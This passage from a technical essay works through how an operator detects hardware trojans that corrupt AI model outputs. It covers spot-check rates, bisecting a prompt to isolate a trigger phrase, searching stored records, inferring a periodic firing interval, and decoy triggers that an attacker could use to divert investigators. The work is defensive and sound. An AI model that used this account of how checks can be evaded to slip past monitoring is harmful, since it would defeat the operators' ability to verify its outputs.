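Suppose a service runs a model with 100 layers, answers a billion requests a day, re-runs 0.1% of them and keeps its records for 90 days. The trojan's trigger is a four-token phrase. A random check finds a wrong answer to a 1,024-token prompt.

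The operator repeats the request ten times on the same chip, ten times on another chip of the same model and once on each of two trusted machines. Both chips make the error every time. The operator then runs the request once more on the original chip and once more on a trusted machine, recording all the activations in both runs, and finds the first layer that gives a wrong output for a correct input. These steps take 24 runs in total.

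The operator next finds the part of the prompt that causes the error. The operator cuts out the first half, the middle half and the last half of the prompt. Because these pieces overlap, a short phrase always lies entirely within at least one of them. The operator runs each piece on the suspect chip and on a trusted machine, keeps a piece that still causes an error, and divides it the same way. Seven rounds reduce 1,024 tokens to eight and take 42 runs. Removing single tokens from each end until the error disappears takes six more tests, or 12 runs, and identifies the four-token phrase.

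A text search of the 90 billion stored requests then finds, say, 60 that contain the phrase. Re-running these confirms which answers were wrong. The whole investigation has taken 138 runs, compared with the million the operator makes every day. Uniform sampling would need 1.5 billion re-runs on average to find each of the 60.

Catching the first corrupted request was the hard part, because re-running a random 0.1% of requests had only a 6% chance of finding any of the 60 that were corrupted over 90 days.

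The example is also an easy one. If the trigger is a pattern of activations, shortening the prompt may change the pattern and stop the error. A text search then won't help, and the operator has to re-run requests similar to the first one that failed. If the 100,000 most similar requests contain half of the 60 wrong answers, finding each one takes about 3,300 re-runs. This is still far better than uniform sampling, but there may be no gain if the trigger is unrelated to the similarity the operator measures.

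If a trojan fires at regular intervals, the operator can use the gaps between caught errors to narrow down the interval. Suppose random checks of a million-step training run catch errors at steps 120,000, 150,000 and 200,000. The gaps are 30,000 and 50,000 steps, so the interval must divide 10,000 evenly. Re-running every 10,000th step takes 100 re-runs and tests the longest possible interval, 10,000 steps. If all 100 steps are wrong, the operator can test shorter intervals by re-running a few steps between them.

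### Records, spare capacity and a minimum rate

Adaptive sampling can't start until the operator has a catch or another clue, such as a user's complaint, a missing file or a sudden jump in the training loss. Until then, the chance of catching a trojan that fires once is still p, whatever the operator plans to do after a first catch.

The operator needs to keep records for as long as it takes to catch the first wrong answer. If a trojan fires once a day and the operator re-runs 0.1% of the work, the first catch takes 1,000 days on average. A 90-day record would then contain only about 90 of the roughly 1,000 wrong answers. Similarly, the coordinator in Sarmenta's model cannot go back to finished batches, so errors there are final.

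Storing the text is feasible, since at 1,500 tokens per request and four bytes per token, a billion requests a day take up six terabytes, or six petabytes over 1,000 days. Storing all the activations is infeasible because, with 100 layers and 8,192 two-byte values per layer and token, each request would need about 2.5 gigabytes. The operator can recompute the correct activations later on trusted hardware, but can't recover the suspect chip's wrong ones if the error doesn't recur. Keeping people's conversations for three years would also be a serious privacy problem, so some operators will have to accept a shorter record and a less complete search.

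An investigation needs trusted machines at short notice, and if it takes them from random checks, an attacker can exploit this. Belenkiy and colleagues consider colluding workers who return wrong answers to make the coordinator spend more time checking. A trojan's designer could similarly add an obvious trigger as a decoy, so that the operator concentrates on one kind of request while a different trigger corrupts another kind.

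The minimum rate of random checks should therefore stay the same during an investigation, and it should never fall because a chip's past checks found no errors. Suppose an operator can re-run 1% of its work and reserves a fifth of that capacity for investigations. If it randomly checks the remaining 0.8%, it needs 373 corrupted units of work, instead of 299, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. When there is nothing to investigate, the operator can use the reserve for extra random checks, which brings the rate back to 1% most of the time.
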